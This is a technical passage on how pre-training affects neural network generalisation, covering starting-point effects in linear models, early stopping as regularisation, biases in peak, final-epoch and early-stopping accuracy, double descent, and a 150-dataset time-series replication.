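- From (1.5, 0): (0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0.25) + (0.25, −0.25)
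- From (0, 1.5): (2, −1.5) = (0.25, 0.25) + (1.75, −1.75)

Training removes the (1, 1) part of each starting error and leaves the other part, which the data do not constrain, unchanged. The squared lengths of the remaining parts are 2, 0.125 and 6.125, as in the table. A start therefore helps if it is close to the truth in the directions the data do not constrain, and its distance in the other directions is irrelevant. For instance, (12, 10) is much further from the truth than any of the three starts above, but its error of (−10, −10) lies entirely along (1, 1), so training ends at exactly (2, 0).

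Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give the general rule, which they credit to earlier work. If a linear model has fewer training examples than weights, starts from w₀ and fits noise-free labels perfectly, its test error is

‖Σ^{1/2} P⊥(w* − w₀)‖²

where w* holds the true weights and P⊥ keeps only the directions that the training inputs do not cover. Σ is the covariance of the inputs, so an error in an unseen direction matters only as far as new inputs vary in that direction. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the same point about linear regression, and *Features are fate* (2024) proves that the unseen part of the pre-trained weights also survives fine-tuning in a linear network.

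Shachaf and colleagues tested these ideas on MNIST with a linear model, pre-training it to separate one pair of digits and fine-tuning it on another. With 15 training images, the squared distance between the two tasks' weights accounted for 68% of the variation in test error across pairs. A bound that also used the inputs' covariance accounted for 89%.

With a second training example, x = (1, −1) with label 2, the remaining error would show up in training, and every start would end at (2, 0). In a linear model, the start matters only while the labelled data leave some directions in weight space unconstrained. This mechanism could therefore explain a benefit on a small dataset, but not the benefit that Erhan and colleagues still found after 10 million digits, which they need separate basins to explain.

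If the data determine the answer completely, the start can still affect speed. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a linear network with one hidden layer learns each link between an input pattern and an output through a product of weights, u. When the link has strength s, u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where τ sets the time scale. With s = 1, u takes about 5.8τ to grow from 0.001 to 0.99, but only 2.3τ to get there from 0.5. Both starts lead to the same solution. Pre-training provides the larger starting value only if the main patterns of variation in the inputs are also the ones that the task depends on, which is roughly true of MNIST. But Saxe and colleagues obtained the same speed from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the lengths of the signals passing through them and need no data. They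 do not expect the analysis to carry over completely to nonlinear networks.

### Early stopping as a penalty on distance

The runs above continued until the model fitted its example exactly, which is a mistake if the label is wrong. Suppose the label is 3 instead of 2. Full training from (1.5, 0) now ends at (2.25, 0.75), with a squared error of 0.625. Stopping halfway gives (1.875, 0.375), with a squared error of 0.156.

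An explicit penalty on the distance from the start can produce the same result:

minimise (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w − w₀‖²

The larger λ is, the less the weights move from w₀ to fit the data. In the example, λ = 2 gives exactly the halfway point.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies training that starts with the weights at zero and takes infinitely small steps. Stopping at time t gives the exact solution to a penalised least-squares problem. The penalty is quadratic, like the one above, but is stronger in directions where the inputs vary little and weakens as t grows. The expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times the error under the ordinary penalty with λ = 1/t.

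The result extends to a pre-trained start if we measure the weights from w₀ instead of from zero and replace each label with the pre-trained model's error on it. The penalty then applies to the distance from the pre-trained weights. In the example, stopping at t = 0.5 moves the weights 63% of the way to a perfect fit, compared with 50% for the matching penalty, λ = 2. As t increases, the weights approach the perfect fit closest to the start, so the start affects the final weights even without early stopping.

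Erhan and colleagues drew this parallel in 2010. They noted that the number of steps multiplied by the step size behaves like the reciprocal of a penalty's strength, and that no one had formally analysed pre-training in this way.

### Where the analogy weakens in deep networks

Deep networks also tend to stay near their initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, present evidence that stochastic gradient descent limits how far the weights move, but leave open why it does so and whether this is enough to explain generalisation. Shachaf and colleagues doubt that distance explains generalisation, citing experiments and theory against it.

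Their own analysis shows that depth changes the rule even if the network still computes a linear function. Suppose the label is again 2 and training starts at (4, 0), which points in the same direction as the true weights but is twice as long. The single-layer model ends at (3, −1), with a squared error of 2. As layers are added to a linear network, the endpoint approaches the true weights, (2, 0). Training the single-layer model changes only the part of the weights that affects its predictions on the training data. In the deep network, the layers multiply together, and training also rescales the rest of the weights by the same factor. The direction of the starting point then matters more than its distance from the true weights. The proof assumes that the weights were balanced across layers before pre-training, which holds approximately if they were very small.

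A bad starting point can make a real deep network generalise much worse. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas first trained image classifiers on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels set to zero, then trained the same networks on the correct labels. A ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, reached 100% training accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from either start, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and only 56.0% after training on random labels. Its weights moved less than a quarter as far from the bad start as from the random one, relative to their final size.

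The bad start used no images beyond the training set, and the network could fit the training data perfectly from either start. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a starting point alone can change how well a modern network generalises. It does not show that a good start can help as much as the bad start harmed.

However, the effect largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues changed the training procedure. Starting from the bad weights, the network reached 89.4% with randomly cropped and flipped images, 83.2% with an L2 penalty, and 89.0% with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Any two of these together removed nearly all the difference between the starts. With cropping and flipping plus the L2 penalty, for example, the network reached 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from random weights.

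The linear example explains part of this. Weight decay shrinks w₁ − w₂ at every step, so after enough training all three starting points lead to the same endpoint. It would therefore erase both the advantage of starting at (1.5, 0) and the harm of starting at (0, 1.5). But momentum would not change the endpoint in the linear model, because it only adds up past gradients, which all point along (1, 1). It must have helped the deep network in some other way.

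### Penalties that pre-training reshapes

Pre-training can also affect the result of fine-tuning after the function it learned has been erased. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study diagonal linear networks. These networks multiply each input by its own coefficient, which is built from a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. After pre-training, the researchers reset the second layer and rebalance the first so that the network outputs zero for every input. Only the sizes of the first-layer weights remain from pre-training. During fine-tuning, a coefficient with a larger first-layer weight can grow faster.

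They derive the exact penalty that fine-tuning implicitly minimises among all the solutions that fit the training data. In one limiting case it is

Σ_d β_d² / |p_d|

where β_d is the new coefficient of input d and p_d its pre-trained one. This makes it cheap to use inputs that mattered in pre-training. In the two-weight example, equal pre-trained coefficients lead to the solution (1, 1), while coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to (1.8, 0.2) and reduce the squared error from 2 to 0.08.

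Other settings make pre-training irrelevant. If the weights are very large before pre-training, the penalty becomes a plain sum of squares that ignores the pre-trained coefficients. If the first layer starts out much smaller than the second, the penalty can approach the sum of absolute values, which favours solutions that use few inputs, regardless of which ones mattered in pre-training. An intermediate regime favours both pre-trained inputs and solutions with few inputs, although it cannot do both fully. Whether a pre-training task regularises fine-tuning therefore depends on the weights the network had before pre-training.

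Anguita and colleagues also pre-trained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. Starting pre-training with unusually small weights in the earlier layers improved generalisation after fine-tuning, and starting with larger weights throughout the network worsened it, as the theory predicts. These results support the theory only qualitatively, because the researchers did not control how many features the tasks shared, and generalisation did not always change steadily with the scale of the starting weights.

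*Understanding How Pretraining Regularizes Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023) makes a related argument for unsupervised pre-training, based on Tikhonov regularisation. This method adds a penalty ‖Γw‖² to the loss, where the matrix Γ sets how strongly each direction in weight space is penalised. The paper interprets a deep network as learning Γ along with the predictor. It proves that pre-training helps the network learn a meaningful Γ, and that this makes training uniformly stable, meaning that changing one training example changes the predictions only slightly. The paper presents this as theoretical support for Erhan and colleagues. But the proof treats training as if it minimised an explicitly penalised loss, while Erhan and colleagues were trying to explain how pre-training regularises without an explicit penalty.

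### Bounds on the benefit of unlabelled data

Some theories instead bound how much unlabelled data can help. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, consider a method that learns a representation from m unlabelled examples and then a predictor on top of it from n labelled ones. Its excess error, the amount above the lowest achievable error, is at most about

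√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n)

where C_Φ and C_Ψ measure the complexity of the possible representations and predictors. The corresponding bound for learning everything from the labelled examples is √(C_Φ∘Ψ/n), where C_Φ∘Ψ is the complexity of the two combined. Pre-training has the better bound if unlabelled data are plentiful and the predictor is much simpler than the whole system.

They obtain sharper bounds when a few hidden factors drive all the inputs. With d inputs, r factors, m unlabelled examples and n labelled ones, the excess error scales as d/m + r/n with pre-training and as d/n without it. For 1,000 inputs, 10 factors, 100,000 unlabelled examples and 2,000 labelled ones, these equal 0.015 and 0.5. The figures leave out constants that can be large, so they don't give the actual size of the error.

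The result also requires the unlabelled data to be informative about the representation. Ge and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input x is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and the label depends on Ax for some unknown matrix A. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so no amount of unlabelled data can help find A.

This theory belongs to the features account, because the method freezes the representation after pre-training rather than using it as a starting point for further training. It also assumes that the unlabelled examples are independent of the labelled ones and much more numerous. Erhan and colleagues used the same MNIST images for both stages, so the bound cannot explain their result.

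Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining*, allow the two stages to use different tasks and different data. Their bound on the excess error adds up these quantities:

- the error on the pre-training task, raised to a power that reflects how well that task transfers
- the complexity of the new output layer, or head, given the pre-trained representation
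- a sampling term that shrinks with the number of labelled examples
- the difference between the inputs used in the two stages
- the error that would remain on the new task even with the best representation for the old one

For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing patches of an image, the pre-training error is raised to the power of one half. Cutting that error to a quarter therefore only halves its contribution.

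The difference between the inputs is a more serious problem. The bound multiplies the largest possible loss by four times the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Once the distance reaches 0.25, the bound is at least as large as the largest possible loss, so it no longer rules anything out. Masked images almost never look like whole ones, so for masked autoencoders the distance is probably close to 1.

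Like Ge and colleagues, Deng and colleagues assume in their theory that only the head learns from the labels. In their experiments, they pre-trained a masked autoencoder on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained it on 4,096 labelled images from another dataset, STL. Test accuracy was 55.3% when they trained only the head and 70.8% when they fine-tuned the whole network, which their theory does not cover.

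## How do early-stopping, final-epoch and peak accuracy measure generalisation?

A network's test accuracy changes from epoch to epoch, so the apparent benefit of pre-training depends on which epoch the experimenter reports. Experimenters usually report the epoch that scored best on a validation set (early stopping), the last epoch, or the epoch that scored best on the test set (peak accuracy). Comparing the same two runs in each of these ways can produce different results, and the differences help to show what pre-training did.

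### Three ways to pick an epoch

Suppose a run lasts T epochs and the experimenter saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each epoch. Let V(t) be the validation accuracy of checkpoint t and A(t) its test accuracy.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stopping accuracy | A(t̂), where t̂ is the epoch with the highest V(t) | Good weights at some point in the run, if the validation set is able to reveal them |
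| Final-epoch accuracy | A(T) | Good weights at the end, which requires learning fast enough and not overfitting afterwards |
| Peak accuracy | The highest A(t) for any t from 1 to T | Good weights at any point, and luck |

Early-stopping and final-epoch accuracy measure networks that someone could deploy, because both networks are chosen without the test labels. Peak accuracy is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, so choosing that network requires the test labels. It is never lower than the other two measures, and it cannot fall as the run gets longer.

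Final-epoch accuracy depends heavily on the number of training epochs, T. In a short run it mostly measures how quickly the network learns, and in a long one it mostly measures how well the network resists overfitting. Changing T can therefore change the size of the benefit from pre-training, and sometimes turn it into a harm.

Early-stopping accuracy depends on the validation set. If a network classifies 80% of all possible examples correctly, its score on 50 validation examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, the standard error is 0.57 points. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so comparisons between them are less noisy than these standard errors imply, but the worse checkpoint can still score higher on a small validation set.

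Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, worked out the consequences for linear models. If training follows the gradient of the training error in infinitely small steps, the validation error changes at the rate

dE_val/dt = −∇E_val · ∇E_train

Early stopping ends training when the validation error stops falling, which happens when the gradients of the training and validation errors are perpendicular. The most probable stopping point is about the same for a small validation set as for an unlimited one, but with a small set the stopping points scatter around it, which raises the expected error. Dodier simulated this with one training set of 20 examples and 1,000 different validation sets of 20. Training stopped partway in 701 cases. In 288 the validation error rose immediately, so training stopped at the start, and in the other 11 it never rose.

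If early stopping ends a run immediately, the model keeps its starting weights. In the earlier two-weight example, that would leave a squared error of 4 from a start at (0, 0) but only 0.25 from (1.5, 0), so a tiny validation set that stopped training this early would exaggerate the value of the better start. In classification experiments, however, fine-tuning usually adds a new output layer with random weights, so a run that stopped immediately would perform badly from either start.

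### Five points, one point or none

The invented runs below use the same network and the same labelled data for 100 epochs. In each run, no epoch missing from the table scores higher than the best one shown.

| Epoch (invented data) | From scratch: validation | From scratch: test | Pre-trained: validation | Pre-trained: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% | 57% | 58% |
| 10 | 77% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
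| 20 | 79% | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| 30 | 81% | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 79% | 78% |

Pre-training raises test accuracy at the final epoch by 5 points, from 73% to 78%. Under early stopping the gain is 1 point, because the epochs selected by validation score are epoch 30 from scratch, where test accuracy is 78%, and epoch 20 with pre-training, where it is 79%. Peak accuracy is 80% with or without pre-training.

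The pre-trained network and the one trained from scratch both peaked at 80% test accuracy, so pre-training did not lead to a better solution. By epoch 100, the network trained from scratch had lost 7 points, while the pre-trained one had lost 2. This suggests that pre-training protected the network against late overfitting, and that early stopping would have provided most of the same protection.

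The remaining point comes from the choice of checkpoint. The from-scratch run lost 2 points by using epoch 30 instead of epoch 20. The pre-trained run also missed its best epoch but lost only 1 point, because its curve is flatter.

The training losses would help confirm this reading. If the from-scratch network has the same or a lower training loss at epoch 100, the pre-trained network's advantage at that point fits the strict sense of a regulariser. If the pre-trained network still has a much higher training loss, it may only be overfitting more slowly, and a longer run would show whether it also drops to 73%.

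Early stopping is a regulariser because it acts much like a penalty on distance from the starting weights. Early-stopping accuracy therefore measures the gain from pre-training on top of another regulariser, while final-epoch accuracy measures the gain without one. Gains of 1 point on the first measure and 5 points on the second could both be correct for these runs.

Other patterns would point to other explanations:

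| Where pre-training helps | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| About equally on all three measures | Training reaches better weights | Compare training losses to separate an optimisation effect from the alternatives |
| On all three in a short run, on none in a long one | Pre-training only saves time | Extend both runs until they level off |
| At the peak but not under early stopping | The validation set misses the better weights, or the pre-trained run fluctuates more | Use a larger validation set and plot the whole curve |
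| Under early stopping but not at the peak | The pre-trained run is steadier, so good weights are easier to pick | Compare the curves around the chosen epochs |
| Under early stopping, with a loss at the final epoch | The pre-trained network learns faster and also overfits sooner | Compare test losses at equal training loss |

Early-stopping, final-epoch and peak accuracy don't measure how well the network fits its training data, so none of them can on its own separate the effects of optimisation from those of regularisation. In their main comparison, Erhan and colleagues plotted test loss against training loss for the whole run, so they did not have to choose an epoch.

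First-epoch accuracy, A(1), is a simple measure of speed. In the example, pre-training leads by 18 points on this measure, far more than on any of the others. But the amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 32 examples, one epoch takes 10 updates on a dataset of 320 examples and 1,000 updates on a dataset of 32,000. A network has barely started learning after 10 updates, but may have learned most of what it will learn after 1,000. Counting the updates needed to reach a chosen accuracy makes datasets easier to compare, although this count is undefined for a run that never reaches that accuracy. In the example, the pre-trained network reaches 80% by epoch 10 and the other network by epoch 20.

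### Why the peak favours unsteady runs

If a run has levelled off and its test accuracy fluctuates around a constant average, the highest of several scores will be above that average even though the network is no longer improving. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected excess is about 1.54σ for 10 scores and 2.51σ for 100.

| Effectively independent checkpoints | Expected excess of the peak, σ = 2 points | Expected excess of the peak, σ = 1 point |
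|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so 100 epochs give far fewer than 100 independent scores. The number of "effectively independent" scores is the number of fully independent scores that would produce the same excess.

This bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose the network trained from scratch averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the pre-trained one averages 81% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 10 effectively independent checkpoints each, their expected peaks are 83.1% and 82.5%. The pre-trained network looks 0.6 points worse, despite its higher average, because its accuracy varies less between checkpoints. Averaging over more random seeds would make the estimated peaks more precise but would not remove the bias, which is present in every run.

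Test accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints for two reasons. The weights keep changing, so some checkpoints really are better than others. The test set is also finite, so some checkpoints happen to suit its particular examples. On a test set of 100 examples, the measured accuracy of a network with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The checkpoint with the highest score would probably do worse on a fresh test set.

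The gap between peak and early-stopping accuracy can be large. Pu and colleagues, who used all three measures on time series, report average peaks 5.1 to 7.5 points above early-stopping accuracy for networks trained from scratch. Even the smallest of these gaps exceeds every average change that pre-training made to early-stopping accuracy in the same experiments. The gap combines the upward bias of the peak with the accuracy lost by choosing an epoch on an imperfect validation set, and the averages alone don't show how much each contributes.

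Peak accuracy is still useful because it shows the best result a run reached. If steady runs with and without pre-training have the same peak on a large test set, pre-training probably did not give access to better weights at any point. Peak accuracy is misleading when researchers treat a small difference in peaks as a difference in generalisation without checking how much each run's accuracy fluctuates.

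### The 20-unit test and its rerun

The stopping rule can also affect training error, and with it the verdict on optimisation. It did so in the test where Bengio and colleagues shrank the top hidden layer to 20 units, to stop a wide top layer from hiding poor lower ones. Their results on MNIST were as follows:

| Starting weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.59% | 2.2% |
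| Layer by layer, with labels | 0% | 1.9% |
| Layer by layer, auto-encoders | 0% | 1.6% |
| Layer by layer, restricted Boltzmann machines | 0% | 1.5% |

Without pre-training, the network could no longer fit all the training digits, and its results varied widely with the starting weights. Bengio and colleagues took this as clear confirmation that the wide top layer had masked an optimisation problem.

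Erhan and colleagues, who included Bengio, later objected that these runs had used early stopping, so the 0.59% might reflect when training ended instead of how closely the network could have fitted the training data. They repeated the experiment without early stopping, again with 20 units in the top layer. This time the pre-trained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error, which is the pattern of a regulariser in the strict sense.

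Erhan and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because early stopping kept the from-scratch networks from getting close to their apparent local minima. This is plausible but uncertain, because the two studies used different measures. Bengio and colleagues reported the percentage of misclassified digits, while the rerun plots the negative log-likelihood, which also depends on how confident the network is. A pre-trained network could therefore have a higher loss in the rerun and still classify every training digit correctly, as it did in the original. Measuring the training loss of the same runs at both the early-stopping epoch and the final epoch would settle whether early stopping caused the difference.

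The objection stands even so. Training error at an early-stopping checkpoint is poor evidence about optimisation, because the stopping rule partly determines it.

With early stopping, unsupervised pre-training reduced test error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, and the advantage remained without early stopping. In this network, unlike the invented one above, pre-training did more than prevent late overfitting.

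### What the choice of checkpoint can cost

"Early stopping" can refer to two procedures. The experimenter can complete the run and then choose the checkpoint with the best validation score, or end the run once the score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs (the patience) and keep the best checkpoint so far. The second procedure saves computation but can miss later improvements.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two procedures. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 datasets of tabular data for up to 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. All the image classifiers started from random weights. For each run they computed how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the peak:

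gap = (peak test score − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / peak test score

They used peak accuracy only as a reference, never to choose a checkpoint. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the table gives the 95th percentile of the accuracy gap, which only one run in 20 exceeded.

| Data | Validation score used to choose | Whole run | Patience of 20 epochs |
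|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tabular | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Images | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |

These gaps are relative to peak accuracy. If the peak is 80%, a gap of 10.4% means the chosen checkpoint has an accuracy of 71.7%, and a gap of 19.8% means it has 64.2%.

On the tabular data, validation accuracy was the better guide when the whole run was available. It was the worse guide when it was also used to decide when to stop training, probably because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong. On a small validation set, it can stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still learning.

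On the images, validation cross-entropy gave the same large gap under both procedures, so stopping too soon was probably not the cause. Cross-entropy and accuracy can be best at different epochs. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which validation loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved, because a few examples had extremely large losses. An experimenter who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may therefore choose one from before accuracy has finished rising.

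The worst results came from image classifiers trained with C-Loss, an alternative loss function that limits the penalty for any single example. With cross-entropy as the validation score, the 95th percentile of the gap was 90.4% with a patience of 20 epochs and 43.2% when the network was chosen from the whole run. A gap of 90.4% means the chosen network had less than a tenth of the peak accuracy. With validation accuracy as the score, the corresponding gaps were 14.0% and 5.1%. No validation score was best in every setting, and the experiments did not include transformers or vary the size of the validation set independently.

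Some of the gap on the tabular datasets is probably due to the upward bias of peak accuracy. The smallest of these datasets have 1,000 examples, so ten-fold cross-validation leaves 100 in each test set. When the peak is chosen from thousands of epochs, a score on 100 examples can easily be several points too high. The comparison between the two procedures is more reliable because both are measured against the same peak.

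These results matter for pre-training because the choice of checkpoint may lower measured accuracy by different amounts in pre-trained and from-scratch networks, which would bias a comparison between them. Pre-training changes the shape of the learning curve, and that shape affects when a patience rule stops training. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) studied two-layer networks whose error stays almost constant for a long period before it falls again. A patience rule could end a from-scratch run on such a plateau. If pre-training lets a network avoid the plateau, it would appear to improve generalisation, although a longer run from scratch might have reached the same accuracy.

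The name of a measure is not enough to identify it. In the same paper, Goldt and colleagues define "early-stopping generalisation error" as the lowest error at any time during training, which corresponds to peak accuracy in the terms used here. This does little harm in their setting. They train one network to imitate another and can calculate the error from the two networks' weights, so chance variation in a test sample cannot distort the minimum. On a real dataset, the same definition would choose the checkpoint by its test score. Two papers' "early stopping" results are therefore comparable only if both chose checkpoints using a separate validation set.

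### When test error falls twice

These measures are easiest to interpret when test error falls once and then levels off or rises. Sometimes it falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports this pattern and a similar one that appears as networks get larger.

Suppose a network's test accuracy is 78% at epoch 20, 70% at epoch 100 and 80% at epoch 1,000, and that its validation accuracy follows the same course. The measures then depend on the length of the run as follows:

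| Length of run (invented data) | Final epoch | Early stopping, patience of 20 | Early stopping, whole run | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 70% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 1,000 epochs | 80% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

Final-epoch accuracy rises by 10 points with longer training, so the drop in accuracy at epoch 100 was temporary. The patience rule stops training around epoch 40, before the second improvement.

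Now suppose that pre-training brings the second improvement forward, so that the pre-trained network already has 80% at epoch 100 and stays there. The final-epoch benefit would be 10 points in a study that ended at epoch 100 and zero in one that ended at epoch 1,000. Pre-training would only have saved time, but researchers running the shorter study could not tell this from test accuracy alone and might attribute the benefit to protection against overfitting.

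Wrong labels in the training data make epochwise double descent more likely. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) derives the pattern in a solvable model and checks the predictions experimentally. It finds that the second descent occurs only if the share of wrong labels exceeds a critical level, and that simple early-stopping rules fail only at intermediate levels of label noise.

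Whether test error falls a second time also depends on network size. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% noisy labels. Networks above a certain width showed the second descent, but the test error of narrower ones did not fall again within 4,000 epochs. This complicates one of the main tests of the regulariser account, which compares the benefit of pre-training in large and small networks. After the same number of epochs, a large network may be in its second descent while a small one has yet to begin its own.

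*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and that each part has its own point at which further training starts to hurt. Adding the parts' error curves together can produce two dips in test error. Adjusting each part's step size can remove the second dip and, according to the paper, significantly improve the result of early stopping. Pre-training changes how much each part still has to learn, so it could plausibly shift or merge the dips.

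Double descent is a concern for only some comparisons. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers no longer expect the effect when training uses early stopping, and that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale. That evidence mainly concerns double descent as network size increases. When double descent occurs over training time, the risk to a comparison is greatest with noisy labels and a fixed number of epochs. An experimenter can check for a second descent by training both networks well beyond the planned end and plotting their full test curves.

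## What happened when the claim was tested on 150 time-series datasets?

In 2023 Pu and colleagues tested Erhan and colleagues' claim on 150 datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats, hand movements or the spectra of food samples. In their main experiments, as in the original experiments on digits, pre-training used only the examples used for fine-tuning.

The researchers concluded that pre-training speeds up fine-tuning but has no regularising effect. Their results support the claim about speed well, at least for two of their three networks. The claim about regularisation is sound if it means that pre-training brought no general benefit, but the results do not rule out benefits in particular networks.

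### Three networks and five ways to pre-train them

Of the 150 datasets, 125 are univariate, with one measurement at each time step, and 25 are multivariate, with 2 to 1,345 measurements per step. Most are small. The univariate datasets average 473 training series, and the smallest has 16. The multivariate ones average 1,866, and the smallest has 12.

The three networks have roughly 500,000 weights each. The LSTM reads a series step by step, in both directions, and carries a memory along as it goes. The convolutional network slides small detectors along the series. In the transformer, every time step can draw information from every other. For each network and dataset, Pu and colleagues tried four unsupervised pre-training tasks and a baseline:

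- TS2Vec cuts two overlapping pieces out of a series and trains the network to represent the shared stretch alike in both, and differently from other moments and other series.
- TS-TCC makes a mildly and a strongly distorted copy of each series and trains the network to predict the later part of one from the earlier part of the other. It also trains the network to give the two copies similar summaries.
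- Masking (Mvts in the paper) sets parts of a series to zero, and the network has to fill them in.
- The triplet task (Srlt) teaches the network to represent pieces of the same series alike and pieces of different series differently.
- The baseline trains the network on random class labels, which carry no information about the series. Earlier work had reported that even this speeds up later training.

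Pre-training lasted 100 epochs. The researchers then added new output layers with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network for 200 epochs, holding back a tenth of the training series for validation. They repeated every combination with five random seeds, for a total of 13,500 fine-tuning runs, including those that started from scratch.

The researchers compared pre-trained networks with the architecture-matched baseline using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences in accuracy across datasets by size, ignoring sign, then adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. If pre-training made no difference, the two sums should be similar. A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 5% of the time. Because the test uses ranks, an enormous gain on one dataset carries only slightly more weight than the next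 largest difference.

### Faster at first, much the same later

In each table cell, the first number is the average for training from scratch. The range after the arrow runs from the worst to the best of the four unsupervised tasks. Accuracies are percentages.

| Data and network | Lowest training loss | Early-stopping accuracy | Final-epoch accuracy | Peak accuracy | First-epoch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
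| Multivariate, LSTM | 0.045 → 0.044–0.046 | 67.9 → 68.3–72.4 | 70.1 → 71.4–72.2 | 75.4 → 76.9–77.5 | 35.5 → 39.5–45.6 |
| Multivariate, transformer | 0.389 → 0.384–0.429 | 68.5 → 68.9–70.7 | 68.0 → 68.0–69.6 | 74.4 → 74.6–75.3 | 41.1 → 36.1–41.4 |
| Multivariate, convolutional | 0.012 → 0.008–0.012 | 72.8 → 71.1–75.1 | 73.0 → 72.3–74.2 | 77.9 → 77.5–79.0 | 44.1 → 46.1–47.6 |
| Univariate, LSTM | 0.038 → 0.037–0.041 | 70.4 → 68.3–70.0 | 69.8 → 67.7–68.9 | 77.0 → 76.1–77.2 | 33.8 → 38.5–41.6 |
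| Univariate, transformer | 0.487 → 0.476–0.490 | 66.5 → 65.3–66.8 | 66.0 → 64.8–66.0 | 72.7 → 72.1–73.0 | 39.9 → 37.4–39.2 |
| Univariate, convolutional | 0.012 → 0.013–0.020 | 72.4 → 72.6–74.3 | 73.9 → 73.8–75.4 | 79.4 → 79.0–80.4 | 42.1 → 45.8–47.4 |

None of the 30 comparisons of training loss (five tasks, three networks and two kinds of data) was significant, so there was no sign of an optimisation effect at this size.

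Pre-training did affect first-epoch accuracy. With the unsupervised tasks, the LSTM and the convolutional network gained significantly in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 10.1 percentage points. The transformer had no significant gains, and it lost 5.0 points with TS-TCC on multivariate data. Random labels never produced a significant gain, despite the earlier report.

The univariate LSTM shows that an early lead from pre-training can disappear. After one epoch, the network pre-trained on unsupervised tasks was 4.7 to 7.8 points ahead of the same network trained from scratch, but by the last epoch it was 0.9 to 2.1 points behind. That first epoch contains only about 14 updates on an average univariate dataset. Any saving is also limited to fine-tuning. Each pre-trained network had already trained for 100 epochs on the same series, so unless someone reuses the weights, this kind of pre-training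 probably uses more computation than it saves.

### Eleven significant results out of 90

Pu and colleagues use "regularisation" in the broad sense, so a gain in any of the three later accuracies would count. That gives 90 comparisons, of which 11 were significant. Pre-training improved accuracy in 7 of these and reduced it in 4. If pre-training had made no difference, a 5% threshold would still have produced about 4.5 significant results by chance. The 11 come from only seven combinations of data, network and task. The table gives the change in percentage points, with significant changes in bold.

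| Data, network and task | Early stopping | Final epoch | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate, transformer, TS2Vec | **+2.2** | **+1.6** | +0.6 |
| Multivariate, convolutional, masking | **+2.3** | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Multivariate, LSTM, triplet | +2.9 | +1.8 | **+2.1** |
| Univariate, convolutional, TS2Vec | **+1.9** | +0.7 | **+1.0** |
| Univariate, convolutional, TS-TCC | +0.8 | +0.6 | **+0.5** |
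| Univariate, LSTM, masking | **−2.1** | −2.1 | **−0.9** |
| Univariate, transformer, masking | −1.2 | **−1.2** | **−0.6** |

If the 90 tests were independent, chance would produce 11 or more significant results in only about one study in 200. But the tests are closely related, because the three accuracies come from the same runs and all five tasks share one set of from-scratch runs for each network and kind of data. If those from-scratch runs happen to go badly, pre-training looks good on every task. Something like this may have happened with the LSTM. On multivariate data, all 15 of its comparisons favoured pre-training, including those with random labels, while on univariate data, 14 of 15 favoured training from scratch.

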